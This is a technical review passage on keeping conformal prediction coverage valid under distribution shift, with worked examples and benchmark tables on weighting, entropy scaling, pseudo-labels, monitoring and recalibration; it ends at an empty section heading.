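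Lee computed concentration on validation data for LightGBM models in 16 tasks, eight from the supply chain and eight from other datasets. Concentration had a rank correlation of 0.85 with coverage loss (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.96). Lee provisionally counts a model as vulnerable if its concentration exceeds 40%, and defines a failure as an average coverage loss of more than 15 points. This cutoff flagged six tasks, five of which failed. The false alarm was the sales office task, with a concentration of 43%. The cutoff missed KDDCup99, a network-intrusion dataset with a concentration of 21%, where the loss ranged from almost nothing to 74 points depending on the seed.

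These results are weaker than they look because Lee derived the cutoff from the supply-chain tasks, which account for four of the five correct alarms. One of those four, the shipping point task, had a median loss of only 1 point. The rule caught one of the two failures outside the supply chain.

Four of the eight outside datasets also had no real shift. Their coverage would have held at any concentration, but their concentrations happened to be low, between 9% and 31%, so they strengthen the correlation without testing whether concentration predicts failure. Lee also excluded a dataset with only three classes, and including it lowers the correlation to 0.65.

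The number of classes might also explain the coverage loss. Within the supply chain, its correlation with the loss was 0.74, close to the 0.83 for concentration, and eight tasks are too few to separate the two. Over all 16 tasks, concentration still had a correlation of 0.77 with the loss after adjustment for class count, while class count had almost none after adjustment for concentration. These 16 tasks again include the four datasets without a shift.

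Concentration was less reliable for other models. The table applies the 40% cutoff to each model's own concentration on the eight supply-chain tasks.

| Model | Rank correlation | Failures flagged | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.83 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| CatBoost | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| XGBoost | 0.55 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Neural network | 0.43 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0.30 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

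The neural network failed on seven tasks, and the rule missed five of them. On two of those five, the network lost 61 and 78 points of coverage with a concentration of only 28%, so spreading importance over several inputs did not prevent the loss. (Lee measured this network's concentration by shuffling inputs, not with SHAP.) A high concentration is a good reason to examine the dominant input, especially if it is an identifier, but a low one is no evidence that coverage will hold, particularly for models other than LightGBM.

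### Changes in what the model relies on

A user can also monitor a model's explanations after deployment. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, tested whether the explanations change before coverage falls. They simulated a stream of graphs (networks of nodes and edges) in which a classifier could recognize one class from either of two patterns. Their alarm tracked how much importance the classifier still gave to the kinds of edges it had relied on at calibration.

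In streams of 130 steps, the alarm came a median of 8 to 13 steps before coverage collapsed in three of four gradual drifts. In the fourth, which rewired edges through new nodes, it came 14 steps after the collapse, though a second statistic added afterwards did give an early warning. The warning could come early only because the model had learned both patterns, so coverage held for a while after the first disappeared. When both disappeared at once, there was no early warning.

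The alarm stayed silent in all 30 runs with a harmless change, but also in all 30 runs where extra background edges destroyed coverage while leaving both patterns intact. A simpler detector that compared graph structure caught this failure. When thresholds were set to avoid false alarms on the harmless runs, it also warned earlier overall, with a median lead of 8 steps compared with 3 for the alarm. At its default threshold, however, it raised false alarms in 87% of the harmless runs. The model's uncertainty gave no early warning at any threshold.

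### What a small labeled sample reveals

With even a few target labels, a user can check whether forecast errors have grown. In the engineering benchmark, this growth tracked the loss of coverage. A model's target errors have to be compared with its own source errors, because a model with small errors can still have low coverage if its intervals are narrow. For this reason, the three methods with the smallest errors under hard shift covered only 40% to 55% of cases.

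The most direct check is to label a random sample and count how many prediction sets contain the true answer. If 41 of 50 do and the target is 90%, measured coverage is 82%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 69% to 91%. Coverage could have fallen more than 20 points below the target, or not at all. If true coverage were still 90%, a count of 41 or fewer would occur about 6% of the time. With 82 of 100, the interval would be 73% to 89%, which excludes the target.

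The table shows how reliably such a check detects lost coverage. Each row's alarm rule keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5% when true coverage is 90%.

| Labels | Misses that trigger an alarm | Chance of alarm at 85% coverage | At 80% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 21% | 56% | 96% |
| 100 | 16 | 43% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 200 | 28 | 68% | 99% | Over 99% |

Fifty labels are enough to detect a collapse in coverage like those on ImageNet-R or the order data, but usually not enough to detect a 5-point gap. They also can't show which classes have lost coverage. The sample has to be random. For example, a courier firm that counts only the deliveries customers complain about will underestimate its coverage.

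Repeating the check increases the risk of a false alarm. With 50 new labels every week, the rule in the table has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm at each check and a 72% chance of at least one in a year. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) addresses this with limits that stay valid however often the user checks. It also gets more from the labels by combining them with a model's predictions on unlabeled cases.

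Suppose a language model marks 86% of 5,000 unlabeled cases as covered. On 50 labeled cases, it marks 44 as covered when only 41 are, so it overstates coverage by 6 points, and the corrected estimate is 80%. If those three cases are the model's only errors on the labeled sample, the standard error is 3.4 points, down from 5.4 using the labeled cases alone. Labeling another 75 cases would reduce it by about as much.

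## Restoring coverage by reweighting the calibration data

Under covariate shift, the source data contain the same kinds of cases as the target data, but in different proportions. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, reweights the calibration data to match the target proportions before setting the threshold. It requires a sample of target inputs but no target labels.

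### How weights move the threshold

The weight of an input x is the ratio of how common it is on the target to how common it is on the source:

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x).

Each calibration score counts in proportion to the weight of its input. The total also includes the test case's weight, and the method treats the test score as infinite because it is unknown. The threshold is the smallest calibration score for which the scores at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal rule with the n + 1 correction.

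Suppose, as in the first section, that rush-hour deliveries rise from 25% to 70% of a courier firm's deliveries. Each rush-hour delivery then has a weight of 0.70/0.25 = 2.8, and each quiet-hour delivery has a weight of 0.30/0.75 = 0.4. The firm calibrates at 90% on 100 past deliveries, 25 of them at rush hour, so the weights sum to 100. The nine largest errors exceed the ordinary threshold. If seven of these occurred at rush hour and two in quiet hours, their weights sum to 20.4, so the ordinary intervals would miss about 20% of deliveries after the shift.

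For a new rush-hour delivery, the total weight is 102.8, and at most a tenth of it, 10.28, may lie above the threshold. The delivery's own weight uses 2.8 of that. The remaining 7.48 leaves room for two rush-hour errors but not three, so the threshold rises to the third-largest rush-hour error.

The interval becomes infinite when the test case's own weight exceeds a share α of the total. Suppose the calibration weights again sum to 100 and a new delivery is of a kind that has become 12 times as common, so its weight is 12. The delivery then has 10.7% of the total weight of 112. The calibration errors have the other 89.3%, which is less than the required 90%, so no finite threshold exists. With a weight of 11, the delivery's share would be 9.9% and the interval would stay finite. In general, the interval is infinite when w(x) is more than α/(1−α) times the sum of the calibration weights, which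 is one-ninth of the sum at 90% nominal coverage and one-nineteenth at 95%.

The true ratio is rarely available, so users usually estimate it with a classifier that tells source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of both and gives an input an 80% chance of coming from the target, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Multiplying every weight by the same constant has no effect, because the constant cancels when the weights are normalized.

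The coverage guarantee holds exactly only when the weights use the true ratio. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* cites a result by Lei and Candès that the expected loss of coverage is at most the average absolute error of the weights on source data. An average error of 0.1 could therefore reduce expected coverage by up to 10 percentage points.

### Effective sample size

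Weighting makes the threshold depend on fewer cases. A common rule of thumb for how many remain is the effective sample size,

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the courier's 100 deliveries, the squared weights sum to 75 × 0.16 + 25 × 7.84 = 208, so the ESS is 100²/208, or about 48. If one delivery had a weight of 50 and the other 99 shared the remaining 50 equally, the ESS would be about 4.

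Tibshirani and colleagues measured this effect on the resampled airfoil data described earlier. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals covered an average of 82.2% of the shifted cases. Exact weights raised the average to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between splits than without a shift.

Pournaderi (2026) proves in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* that the size of this variation depends on the variance of the ratio, not on its maximum, so inputs with very large weights are harmless if they are rare enough. In the courier example, if all the misses occur at rush hour, Pournaderi's large-sample formula gives coverage a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points with 100 calibration deliveries, compared with 3 without weights. Coverage can vary less with estimated weights than with the exact ratio when the estimate uses the calibration inputs themselves.

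A user who needs adequate coverage from a particular calibration set, not just on average, can run the method at a stricter nominal rate. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives how much stricter the rate must be.

### Infographics and camera traps

DomainNet contains images of the same kinds of object in six styles: photographs, sketches, clip art, paintings, quick drawings and infographics. Yilmaz and Heckel chose infographics as the target because the coverage gap was insignificant for the other styles. Their image classifier was trained on images from both source and target. A second classifier estimated the weights from the image classifier's internal features.

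Weighting closed the coverage gap when labeled images of all six styles were available for calibration. With only photographs, it closed less of the gap, and QTC, the label-free method in the next section, did slightly better. The first result has limited practical use because the six styles include infographics, and a user with labeled infographics could calibrate on them directly. Calibrating on photographs alone is the more realistic test, and few photographs resemble an infographic closely enough to substitute for one.

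In the iWildCam dataset, the shift is to new places instead of new styles. The dataset contains photographs of 182 animal species from camera traps around the world. *Weight Clipping* reports 30 trials, each with 20 source locations and 20 target locations, at a target coverage of 80%. Ordinary conformal prediction's average coverage was well below 80%. Weighting brought the average back to about 80%, but coverage still varied between trials.

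Clipping the weights narrowed this variation. The method fits the ratio under the condition that no weight exceeds a cap. This introduces a bias, because the most underrepresented inputs now count for too little. The bias can reduce coverage by at most the amount that the cap lowers the average weight on source data. For example, if 1% of source cases have a weight of 20 and the cap is 10, the average falls from 1 to 0.9, so coverage can fall by at most 10 percentage points. Raising the nominal rate by 10 points makes up for the largest possible loss.

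Average coverage stayed close to 80% with low caps but fell significantly short with caps of 40 and 80. Loose clipping lowered coverage, which fits the paper's argument that large weights make the threshold unstable. But uncapped weights averaged about 80% coverage, which is odd because a very loose cap should behave much like no cap. Until someone explains this, users should test several caps on past shifts instead of relying on one.

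### Molecules unlike those in the calibration data

A classifier can give extreme weights when the source and target data overlap little. Kernel mean matching avoids this by directly choosing weights, between zero and a fixed cap, that make the weighted calibration inputs resemble the target inputs as closely as possible. It measures this resemblance with a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs.

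Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) tested this approach in *KMM-CP* on five tasks predicting a property of a molecule, such as toxicity. For each task, the target was the 15% of molecules farthest from the center of the dataset. The table gives miscalibration, the distance in percentage points between empirical and nominal coverage, averaged over nine nominal rates from 50% to 90%. The selective version also selects half of the target molecules and makes predictions only for those.

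| Task | No weights | Classifier weights | Kernel mean matching | Selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES (mutations) | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins (entry to the brain) | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG (heart toxicity) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV (blocking the virus) | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Average | 24.4 | 17.8 | 11.3 | 6.3 |

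Kernel mean matching cut average miscalibration by more than half compared with no weights. Classifier weights helped on four tasks but made the HIV results much worse, so weighting with a poor estimate of the density ratio can be worse than not weighting.

The paper's headline reduction in miscalibration, more than 50% compared with existing approaches, is for the selective version. Without selection, kernel mean matching reduces average miscalibration by only about 19% from the 14.0 points of an earlier method based on density estimates. The selective version leaves out the molecules least like the calibration data, which are probably also the hardest. Applying the unweighted threshold to the half it keeps would show how much of the gain comes from the weights.

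This split is a covariate shift by construction, because a molecule's structure alone determines which group it falls in. But every target molecule is farther from the center than every calibration molecule, so by that measure the two groups do not overlap. This may explain why miscalibration on BBB-Martins stayed above 20 points even after selection.

### How often the method abstains

The engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues includes a weighted version of CQR with a nominal coverage of 95%. A logistic regression estimated the weights from unlabeled target inputs. For selective resampling and for the hard shifts, the table shows the method's ESS, the share of target cases with an infinite interval, and coverage on the remaining cases.

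| Dataset | ESS, resampling | Abstained | Coverage | ESS, hard shift | Abstained | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 94% | 47 | 100% | – |
| CCPP | 172 | 0% | 97% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 90% | 10 | 100% | – |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 94% | 86 | 100% | – |
| C-MAPSS | 203 | 1% | 96% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air Quality | 125 | 0% | 97% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

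Under selective resampling, weighting worked well on the four datasets with an ESS above 120. Across the six datasets for which Lawal and colleagues could calculate exact weights, it raised average coverage from 91% to 95% and worst-group coverage from 83% to 92%, counting only the cases it answered. On the three smaller datasets, it abstained on between a quarter and three-quarters of the target data.

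Better weights would not have prevented these abstentions. The method abstained on 28% of cases with the exact weights and 26% with the estimated ones, and coverage was about the same. The remedy is therefore more calibration data of the kind that is common in the target data. This comparison applies only to shifts made by selective resampling. When the shift is made by a cutoff on an input, the source has no cases beyond the cutoff, so no finite weight exists there.

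Under the hard shifts, the method abstained on an average of 85% of cases. The ESS is a poor indicator of this. It was still 86 on Naval, yet every interval was infinite. The ESS is calculated from only the calibration weights, which can be fairly even while a target case far outside the source range has an enormous weight. Users should therefore check the test weights as well.

Abstaining was the right response on the five datasets with a cutoff, but coverage was not always adequate on the few cases the method still answered. On Concrete, it was only 67%, 28 points below the target. Five runs gave about 40 answers, too few for a precise estimate, but a shortfall that large is hard to attribute to chance.

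On C-MAPSS and Air Quality, the relationship between input and outcome had changed, so the guarantee did not apply. The method still covered 97% and 95%, respectively, of the cases it answered. The weights did not ensure this result, because they depend only on the inputs.

### When to reweight

Weighting is the right choice when the relation between input and answer has stayed the same, the source contains every kind of case found on the target, and the calibration data include enough of those cases. A good candidate is a retailer whose customers are now older but buy much as older customers always did. Barber and colleagues stress that correct coverage also requires a ratio that is exact or well approximated, which is difficult with many input variables.

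If the shift is small, weighting may not improve coverage enough to justify the noise it adds. For example, if the total variation distance between source and target inputs is 0.03, a pure covariate shift can lower ordinary coverage by at most about 3 percentage points. Weighting is more useful when the distance is large. Clipping the weights is more useful when a few inputs would otherwise dominate the threshold.

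Weighting is the wrong remedy when intervals are frequently infinite, because the source has too few cases similar to those in the target. Finite sets can be just as uninformative, as in the transfers between intensive care units. Weighting is also the wrong remedy when coverage has fallen but a classifier can barely distinguish source inputs from target inputs, as with the pancreatic tumors. The weights will then all be close to 1 and change almost nothing.

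A random sample of labeled target cases can reveal other failures. If the weighted prediction sets miss the true label in clearly more than a fraction α of these cases, either the weights are poor or something other than the mix of cases has changed. Pournaderi's theory also yields a formal two-sample diagnostic for the covariate-shift assumption.

### Learning from several labeled source domains

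Some users have labeled data from many hospitals or camera locations but no data, not even unlabeled inputs, from the place where they will use the model, so they can't calculate weights. They can instead look for thresholds that reach the target coverage in every known domain and hope that the next one is similar.

*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) compares two ways to build prediction sets using data from several source domains. The robust conformal method trains one classifier on all the domains, then finds a separate threshold for each label in each domain. The prediction set includes every label that passes its threshold in at least one domain. SET-COVER trains the network itself to return small sets, and increases the penalty for missing a label in any domain where that label's coverage is below 90%.

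They tested both on domains absent from training, using three image datasets from the WILDS collection. Camelyon17 contains tissue images with or without a tumor, and each domain is a patient. FMoW contains satellite images, and each domain is a region in a given year. In iWildCam, each domain is a camera location. The table gives the share of new domains in which every label had at least 90% coverage, with the median set size in brackets.

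| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer from an ordinary classifier | 63% (1.00) | 8% (1.00) | 71% (1.00) |
| Thresholds for average coverage across domains | 33% (1.24) | 23% (1.10) | 73% (1.14) |
| Robust conformal | 93% (1.79) | 43% (1.17) | 86% (2.00) |
| SET-COVER | 71% (1.05) | 72% (1.10) | 82% (1.01) |

Robust conformal prediction succeeded most often on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, but mainly by returning large sets. Camelyon17 has only two labels, so a typical set size of 1.79 means about four in five images got both labels. SET-COVER's sets were much smaller. Its clearest gain was on FMoW, where it met the target in 72% of new domains, compared with 8% for the ordinary classifier. On Camelyon17, its lead over that classifier was only 8 points, less than the reported uncertainty of either figure.

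These tests were easier than most deployments because Tsibulsky and colleagues kept only the three most common classes in FMoW and iWildCam and dropped any combination of domain and label with fewer than 100 images. The iWildCam results therefore can't be compared with those for weighting, which involved 182 species and measured marginal coverage. Even in these easier tests, SET-COVER left at least one label below 90% coverage in 18% to 29% of new domains, and a user can't tell whether a new domain is one of them without labels from it.

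## Restoring coverage from the model's outputs on unlabeled target data

A classifier gives probabilities for new inputs as soon as they arrive, and it is often less confident where it makes more mistakes. Several methods use this loss of confidence to enlarge the prediction sets. Unlike weighting, these methods don't need the source to contain cases similar to the target's, but confidence must fall by a suitable amount when accuracy falls.

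### Calibrating on the source at a stricter rate

Suppose a threshold that covers 97% of photographs covers 90% of drawings. A user who wants 90% coverage on drawings can then calibrate on photographs at 97%. Yilmaz and Heckel's Quantile Thresholded Confidence (QTC) estimates this stricter rate without labels for the drawings. Confidence means the probability the model assigns to its top choice. QTC has four steps, described here for a nominal coverage of 90%.

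1. Find the confidence level that 10% of the target images fall below, say 0.25.
2. Compute the share of source images below that level, say 3%.
3. Find the confidence level that the top 10% of source images reach, say 0.98, and compute the share of target images that reach it, say 5%.
4. Take the smaller of the two shares, 3%, as the new miss rate, and calibrate on the labeled source images at 97%.

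With 1,000 calibration images, the threshold moves from the 901st smallest score to the 971st.

The method uses low confidence as a proxy for a miss. In the example, images with confidence below 0.25 are about three times as common on the target as on the source. If misses also become about three times as common, a threshold that misses 3% of source images will miss about 10% of target images.

Yilmaz and Heckel proved that, with unlimited data, the estimate from steps 1 and 2 is exact in a simple model of a shift. The model has two classes and two features, one reliable and one that sometimes points to the wrong class. Errors and low confidence occur only where the unreliable feature is wrong. If the share of such cases doubles from 10% to 20%, errors and low-confidence predictions also double, so 95% coverage on the target requires calibration at 97.5%. In real data, errors and low-confidence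 predictions may not increase in proportion.

In tests with THR at 90% nominal coverage, QTC closed almost the whole coverage gap on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and the BREEDS datasets. The recovery was large on ImageNet-Sketch, where uncorrected coverage was 38%. QTC also greatly reduced the gap for APS on the ImageNet shifts. For RAPS, it reduced the gap but did not close it. The tests did not measure set size, so it is unclear whether the corrected sets for ImageNet-Sketch were small enough to be useful.

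QTC needs both estimates because each can fail. The estimate from step 2 depends on the least confident images, so it can be inaccurate when a network is confident about nearly every image, as is common with few, distinct classes. The estimate from step 3 uses the most confident images and can work better in that case. But it failed on the DomainNet infographics, where the network was so confident that the level in step 3 was close to 1. If 60% of target images reach that level, the estimated miss rate is 60%, which is useless. QTC takes the smaller estimate, which discards this one and always gives the larger prediction sets.

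QTC can also shrink prediction sets. If the model is more confident on the target than on the source, both estimates exceed 10%, and QTC calibrates at a rate below 90%. This is appropriate when the target is easier, but it lowers coverage further when the model is confidently wrong, a problem that may have caused the failures in the supply-chain data.

### Scaling probabilities by entropy

*Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa et al., 2025) introduces two methods, ECP and EACP. ECP (entropy-scaled conformal prediction) computes the entropy of the model's probabilities for every target image. For a nominal coverage of 90%, it sets u to the 90th percentile of these entropies. If u is greater than 1, ECP multiplies every class probability by u, or by u² in a stronger version, before comparing it with the source cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.10 and u = 2, multiplying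 by u includes every class with a probability of at least 0.05, and multiplying by u² includes every class with a probability of at least 0.025.

EACP also updates the network's parameters after each batch of target images to lower the entropy of the network's outputs, giving more weight to images whose outputs already have fairly low entropy. It then applies ECP to the updated network.

The table gives the squared versions' coverage at a nominal rate of 90%, with the average set size in brackets. RxRx1 contains the microscope images of human cells mentioned earlier.

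| Dataset | No correction | ECP | EACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 81% (2.5) | 91% (7.6) | 91% (8.7) |
| ImageNet-R | 50% (3.4) | 72% (23.3) | 80% (16.1) |
| ImageNet-A | 3% (3.4) | 27% (15.1) | 30% (10.1 or 19.1) |
| iWildCam | 84% (3.9) | 88% (5.5) | 89% (5.6) |
| RxRx1 | 84% (82) | 90% (137) | 93% (177) |
| FMoW | 87% (6.2) | 96% (15.3) | 94% (16.4) |

Both methods worked well on the milder shifts but left large coverage gaps on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The ImageNet-A figures call for caution because Kasa and colleagues give two set sizes for EACP. In a further comparison, they report 58% coverage and 204 classes per set for ECP. None of the datasets is clinical. The cell images are the closest, but the task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received.

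Switching from THR to APS provides some of this improvement without any correction. In Kasa and Taylor's tests of ResNet-50, uncorrected APS covered 71% of ImageNet-R with 27 classes per set, about the same as squared ECP. On ImageNet-V2, APS covered 86% with 16 classes per set, while linear ECP did so with 4.2. ECP is therefore clearly better on the mild shift, ImageNet-V2, but on the severe one, ImageNet-R, the advantage comes mainly from updating the network.

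The update helped most with corrupted images. At the highest severity of contrast loss, coverage rose from 9% to 60% with ECP and to 87% with EACP. At the highest level of Gaussian noise, it rose from 7% to 38% with ECP and to 84% with EACP. The update made less difference to the transformer ViT-B, which covered 78% of ImageNet-R with ECP and 79% with EACP, but ViT-B's sets were much smaller, at about eight classes.

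Lowering entropy is also risky because a network can become more certain without becoming more accurate. In that case, the update removes the uncertainty that ECP uses to enlarge the sets. When Kasa and colleagues used a simpler update rule called Tent, EACP's coverage on iWildCam was 85%, compared with 89% for ECP without the update.

The formula compares the target's entropy with the fixed value 1, not with the source's entropy. A task with many similar classes can have high entropy even without a shift, and ECP would still enlarge its sets. This may be why coverage on the satellite images rose to 96%, with sets two and a half times as large as before. With only two classes, entropy is at most ln 2, or 0.69, so ECP never changes the sets and can't help with the many medical tasks that have two possible answers.

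### Using the model's own predictions as labels

Another approach is to calibrate on the model's top choices as if they were true labels (pseudo-labels), which lowered coverage in Sharma and Dutta's audit. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) show why the simplest form of this fails in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. Their score is the strongest competing class's output minus the candidate's. This is negative for the top choice and positive for every other class, so calibrating on top choices gives a negative threshold. Each prediction set then contains either the top choice or nothing, and coverage cannot exceed the model's accuracy.

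Their improved method, source-tuned pseudo-calibration, replaces some of the pseudo-labels with random ones.

1. Keep the top choice as the label where the model's entropy is below a cutoff, and pick a random class where it is above.
2. Choose the cutoff on the source, where true labels are available. The method takes the highest cutoff at which a threshold fitted to these artificial labels still reaches nominal coverage.
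3. Label the target images with the same cutoff and fit the threshold to their scores.

A random class usually has a high score, so the threshold rises when the model is uncertain about more target images. The table gives coverage at a nominal rate of 80%, with set size in brackets. The first three targets are altered copies of small images, with added noise and changes in contrast, brightness and position. CIFAR-10.1 is a new test set for CIFAR-10, so its shift is natural.

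| Target | No correction | Top choices as labels | Source-tuned | ECP | True target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, strong shift | 24% (0.4) | 33% (0.8) | 53% (2.3) | 62% (3.1) | 80% (5.5) |
| CIFAR-10, medium shift | 52% (0.9) | 49% (0.8) | 91% (3.8) | 61% (1.2) | 80% (2.3) |
| CIFAR-100, mild shift | 75% (4.5) | 42% (0.8) | 93% (15.2) | 95% (17.3) | 80% (5.8) |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 66% (0.9) | 63% (0.8) | 92% (2.3) | 71% (1.0) | 80% (1.4) |

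Source-tuned calibration and ECP both respond to entropy, but on CIFAR-10 one had coverage 11 points above the nominal rate and the other 19 points below it. On CIFAR-100, both methods' prediction sets were about three times as large as necessary. The size of the correction therefore depends heavily on the formula, and neither formula reliably brought coverage close to the nominal rate.

The main tests use small images with 10 or 100 classes, and the method scales poorly. In a supplementary test on ImageNet-C at 90% nominal coverage, source-tuned sets covered 99% of images but averaged 508 of the 1,000 classes. ECP's sets covered 82% and averaged 45 classes. The supplement also reproduced ECP's result on ImageNet-R almost exactly.

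Siahkali and colleagues also point out that methods that only move a threshold can't improve the prediction sets at a given coverage, because any two that use the same score and reach the same coverage return the same sets. A label-free method of this kind can at best match calibration with target labels. EACP is an exception because it changes the network.

Angelman, Nizhar and Goldberger (2025), in *Calibrating Without Labels*, report better results with pseudo-labels, with coverage comparable to that from calibrating on true target labels. Their model adapts to the target before calibration, which may make its pseudo-labels more accurate. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* also reduced the coverage gap using unlabeled target data, but with a different method.

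### Why no label-free method can be safe on every target

To prove that unlabeled target data cannot determine class thresholds without further assumptions, Han and colleagues constructed two targets that look identical without labels. The following example applies their construction to a clinic that wants to cover 90% of its influenza cases.

1. On both targets, 80% of patients have a cough and 20% do not.
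2. The model's score for influenza is at most 0.6 for 90% of the patients with a cough. It is at least 0.9 for every patient without one.
3. On target 1, influenza affects 5% of all patients, a random selection of those with a cough. A threshold of 0.6 covers 90% of these cases.
4. On target 2, the same patients have influenza, and so does everyone without a cough. Four-fifths of the influenza cases now have no cough, so a threshold below 0.9 covers at most 20% of them.

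The inputs and the model's outputs are the same on both targets, so a label-free method must return the same sets. To maintain coverage on target 2, it can miss at most 10 of every 100 influenza cases. Since 80 of those cases have no cough, it has to include influenza for at least 70 of them, or 87.5% of patients without a cough. On target 1, all of these inclusions are wrong, and they add 0.20 × 0.875 = 0.175 answers to the average set.

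Collecting unlabeled data from more patients doesn't help, because it only measures the shared inputs more precisely. Randomizing the prediction sets doesn't help either. Marginal coverage has the same problem, since the same images could have true labels that match the model's top choices or never do. Yilmaz and Heckel acknowledge that unlabeled data cannot guarantee coverage in general.

Target 2 is an extreme case, and a doctor might reasonably rule it out. But doing so means adding an assumption about how symptoms relate to disease. Han and colleagues list several assumptions that make label-free calibration possible:

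- Under covariate shift, source records show how often patients without a cough have influenza, provided they include such patients, so the clinic can use weighting.
- Under label shift, separate source thresholds for each class remain valid. In a simulation, their coverage stayed close to nominal in every matched class.
- A known limit on how much the joint distribution of inputs and labels can change also rules out some of the possible targets.

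Siahkali and colleagues instead assume that class frequencies stay fixed and that the images of each class change by a limited amount. This gives a lower bound on coverage, but the bound can be far below the nominal rate. For the mild CIFAR-100 shift, it was 17% for top-choice labels and 36% for the source-tuned method, whose actual coverage was 93%. Calculating these two bounds also required target labels.

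Unlabeled data can sometimes rule out such an assumption but cannot confirm it. Justifying it requires knowledge of how the data arose, such as a record that only the mix of patients changed.

### When confidence is a poor guide

QTC, ECP and source-tuned calibration have no guarantee on an arbitrary target, so how well they work depends on how closely the model's confidence follows its accuracy. Confidence followed accuracy closely enough for ECP to restore coverage on ImageNet-V2, but not on ImageNet-R, where the network's confidence drops too little given how many errors it makes. On the strongly altered MNIST digits, 47% of the source-tuned sets contained the model's top choice but not the true label, so the model was often wrong but not uncertain enough to trigger a large correction.

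When the labels change but the inputs do not, the model's outputs give no indication that coverage has changed. Suppose a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease but continues to see the same patients. The model's probabilities stay the same, so QTC calibrates at the old rate and source-tuned calibration detects no additional uncertainty. Neither method corrects the prediction sets, which may then miss many more diagnoses.

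A harmless change can also lower the model's confidence. If a new camera produces duller images that the model still classifies correctly, these methods enlarge the prediction sets unnecessarily. Because each method sets one threshold or scaling factor for all classes, it can leave some classes almost uncovered, as Conf-OT did.

Users who have labeled data from earlier shifts can test the link between confidence and coverage directly. A hospital that has already changed scanners twice can set aside the labels from both periods, apply the correction, and then use the labels to check coverage and set size. If QTC recommended calibrating at 95% both times but 99% was necessary, the model's confidence falls too little on this hospital's images for QTC to restore coverage. A good result supports using the method for the next scanner, but not for a change in how doctors make the diagnosis.

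## Recalibrating with a small labeled sample from the new domain

Fitting the threshold on labeled cases from the new domain restores marginal coverage, provided those cases are exchangeable with the ones that follow. This holds under any kind of shift, including a change in the relation between input and answer. The user keeps the model and computes the new threshold from the labeled cases' scores with the usual conformal rule.

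### How many labels it takes

A finite threshold requires at least 1/α − 1 labels, which is 9 at a nominal coverage of 90% and 19 at 95%. With 9 labels, the threshold is the largest score, and coverage averages exactly 90% over many such samples. But a user has only one sample, and its coverage can be far from 90%. The table shows the range that contains the coverage of nine samples in ten, calculated from the Beta distribution given earlier.

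| Target labels | Coverage at nominal 90% | Coverage at nominal 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 71.7–99.4% | No finite threshold |
| 19 | 77.4–98.1% | 85.4–99.7% |
| 50 | 82.6–96.0% | 90.9–99.3% |
| 200 | 86.4–93.3% | 92.3–97.3% |
| 500 | 87.7–92.1% | 93.3–96.5% |

A few extra labels can make the prediction sets larger. With a 90% coverage target, the threshold is the largest calibration score for any sample of 9 to 18 labels, so average coverage rises from 90% at 9 labels to 94.7% at 18. At 19 labels, the threshold becomes the second-largest score, and average coverage returns to 90%.

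A user needs at least 29 labels to be 95% sure that the particular sample they drew gives at least 90% coverage. With 29 labels, the threshold is the largest score, and coverage is below 90% only if all 29 scores fall below the 90th percentile of the target domain's scores. The probability of that is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. With 200 labels, the user can get the same assurance by setting the threshold at the 188th smallest score instead of the usual 181st, which raises average coverage to 93.5%.

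If the coverage gap is small, recalibrating with a few target labels may widen it. The old threshold gave 87% coverage on the satellite images mentioned earlier. A new threshold based on 50 labels has about a one-in-five chance of giving lower coverage than that, and one based on 200 labels has about a one-in-twelve chance.

### Blood cells

*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* describes a classifier developed and tested on images from 78 patients. The study then applied it to 2,000 images of healthy people's cells from another collection, Raabin-WBC. When 1,000 of these images were used for calibration, coverage on the other 1,000 was 90.2% at a nominal 90% and 94.6% at a nominal 95%.

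However, recalibration had little to correct, because the original threshold already gave 89.8% and 94.1% coverage on all 2,000 images. The local labels were useful mainly for showing that it still worked, and a smaller sample could have ruled out a large loss of coverage.

Under the study's plan, a pathologist reviews every empty set and every set with several cell types, so the number of these sets affects the laboratory's workload. At 90%, 98 sets were empty and 62 held several types, so 16% of images needed review. At 95%, 54 were empty and 64 held several types, so the stricter rate reduced review to 12% of images. All 98 misses at 90% were empty sets, so no set sent to the laboratory without review was wrong.

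### Toxic compounds

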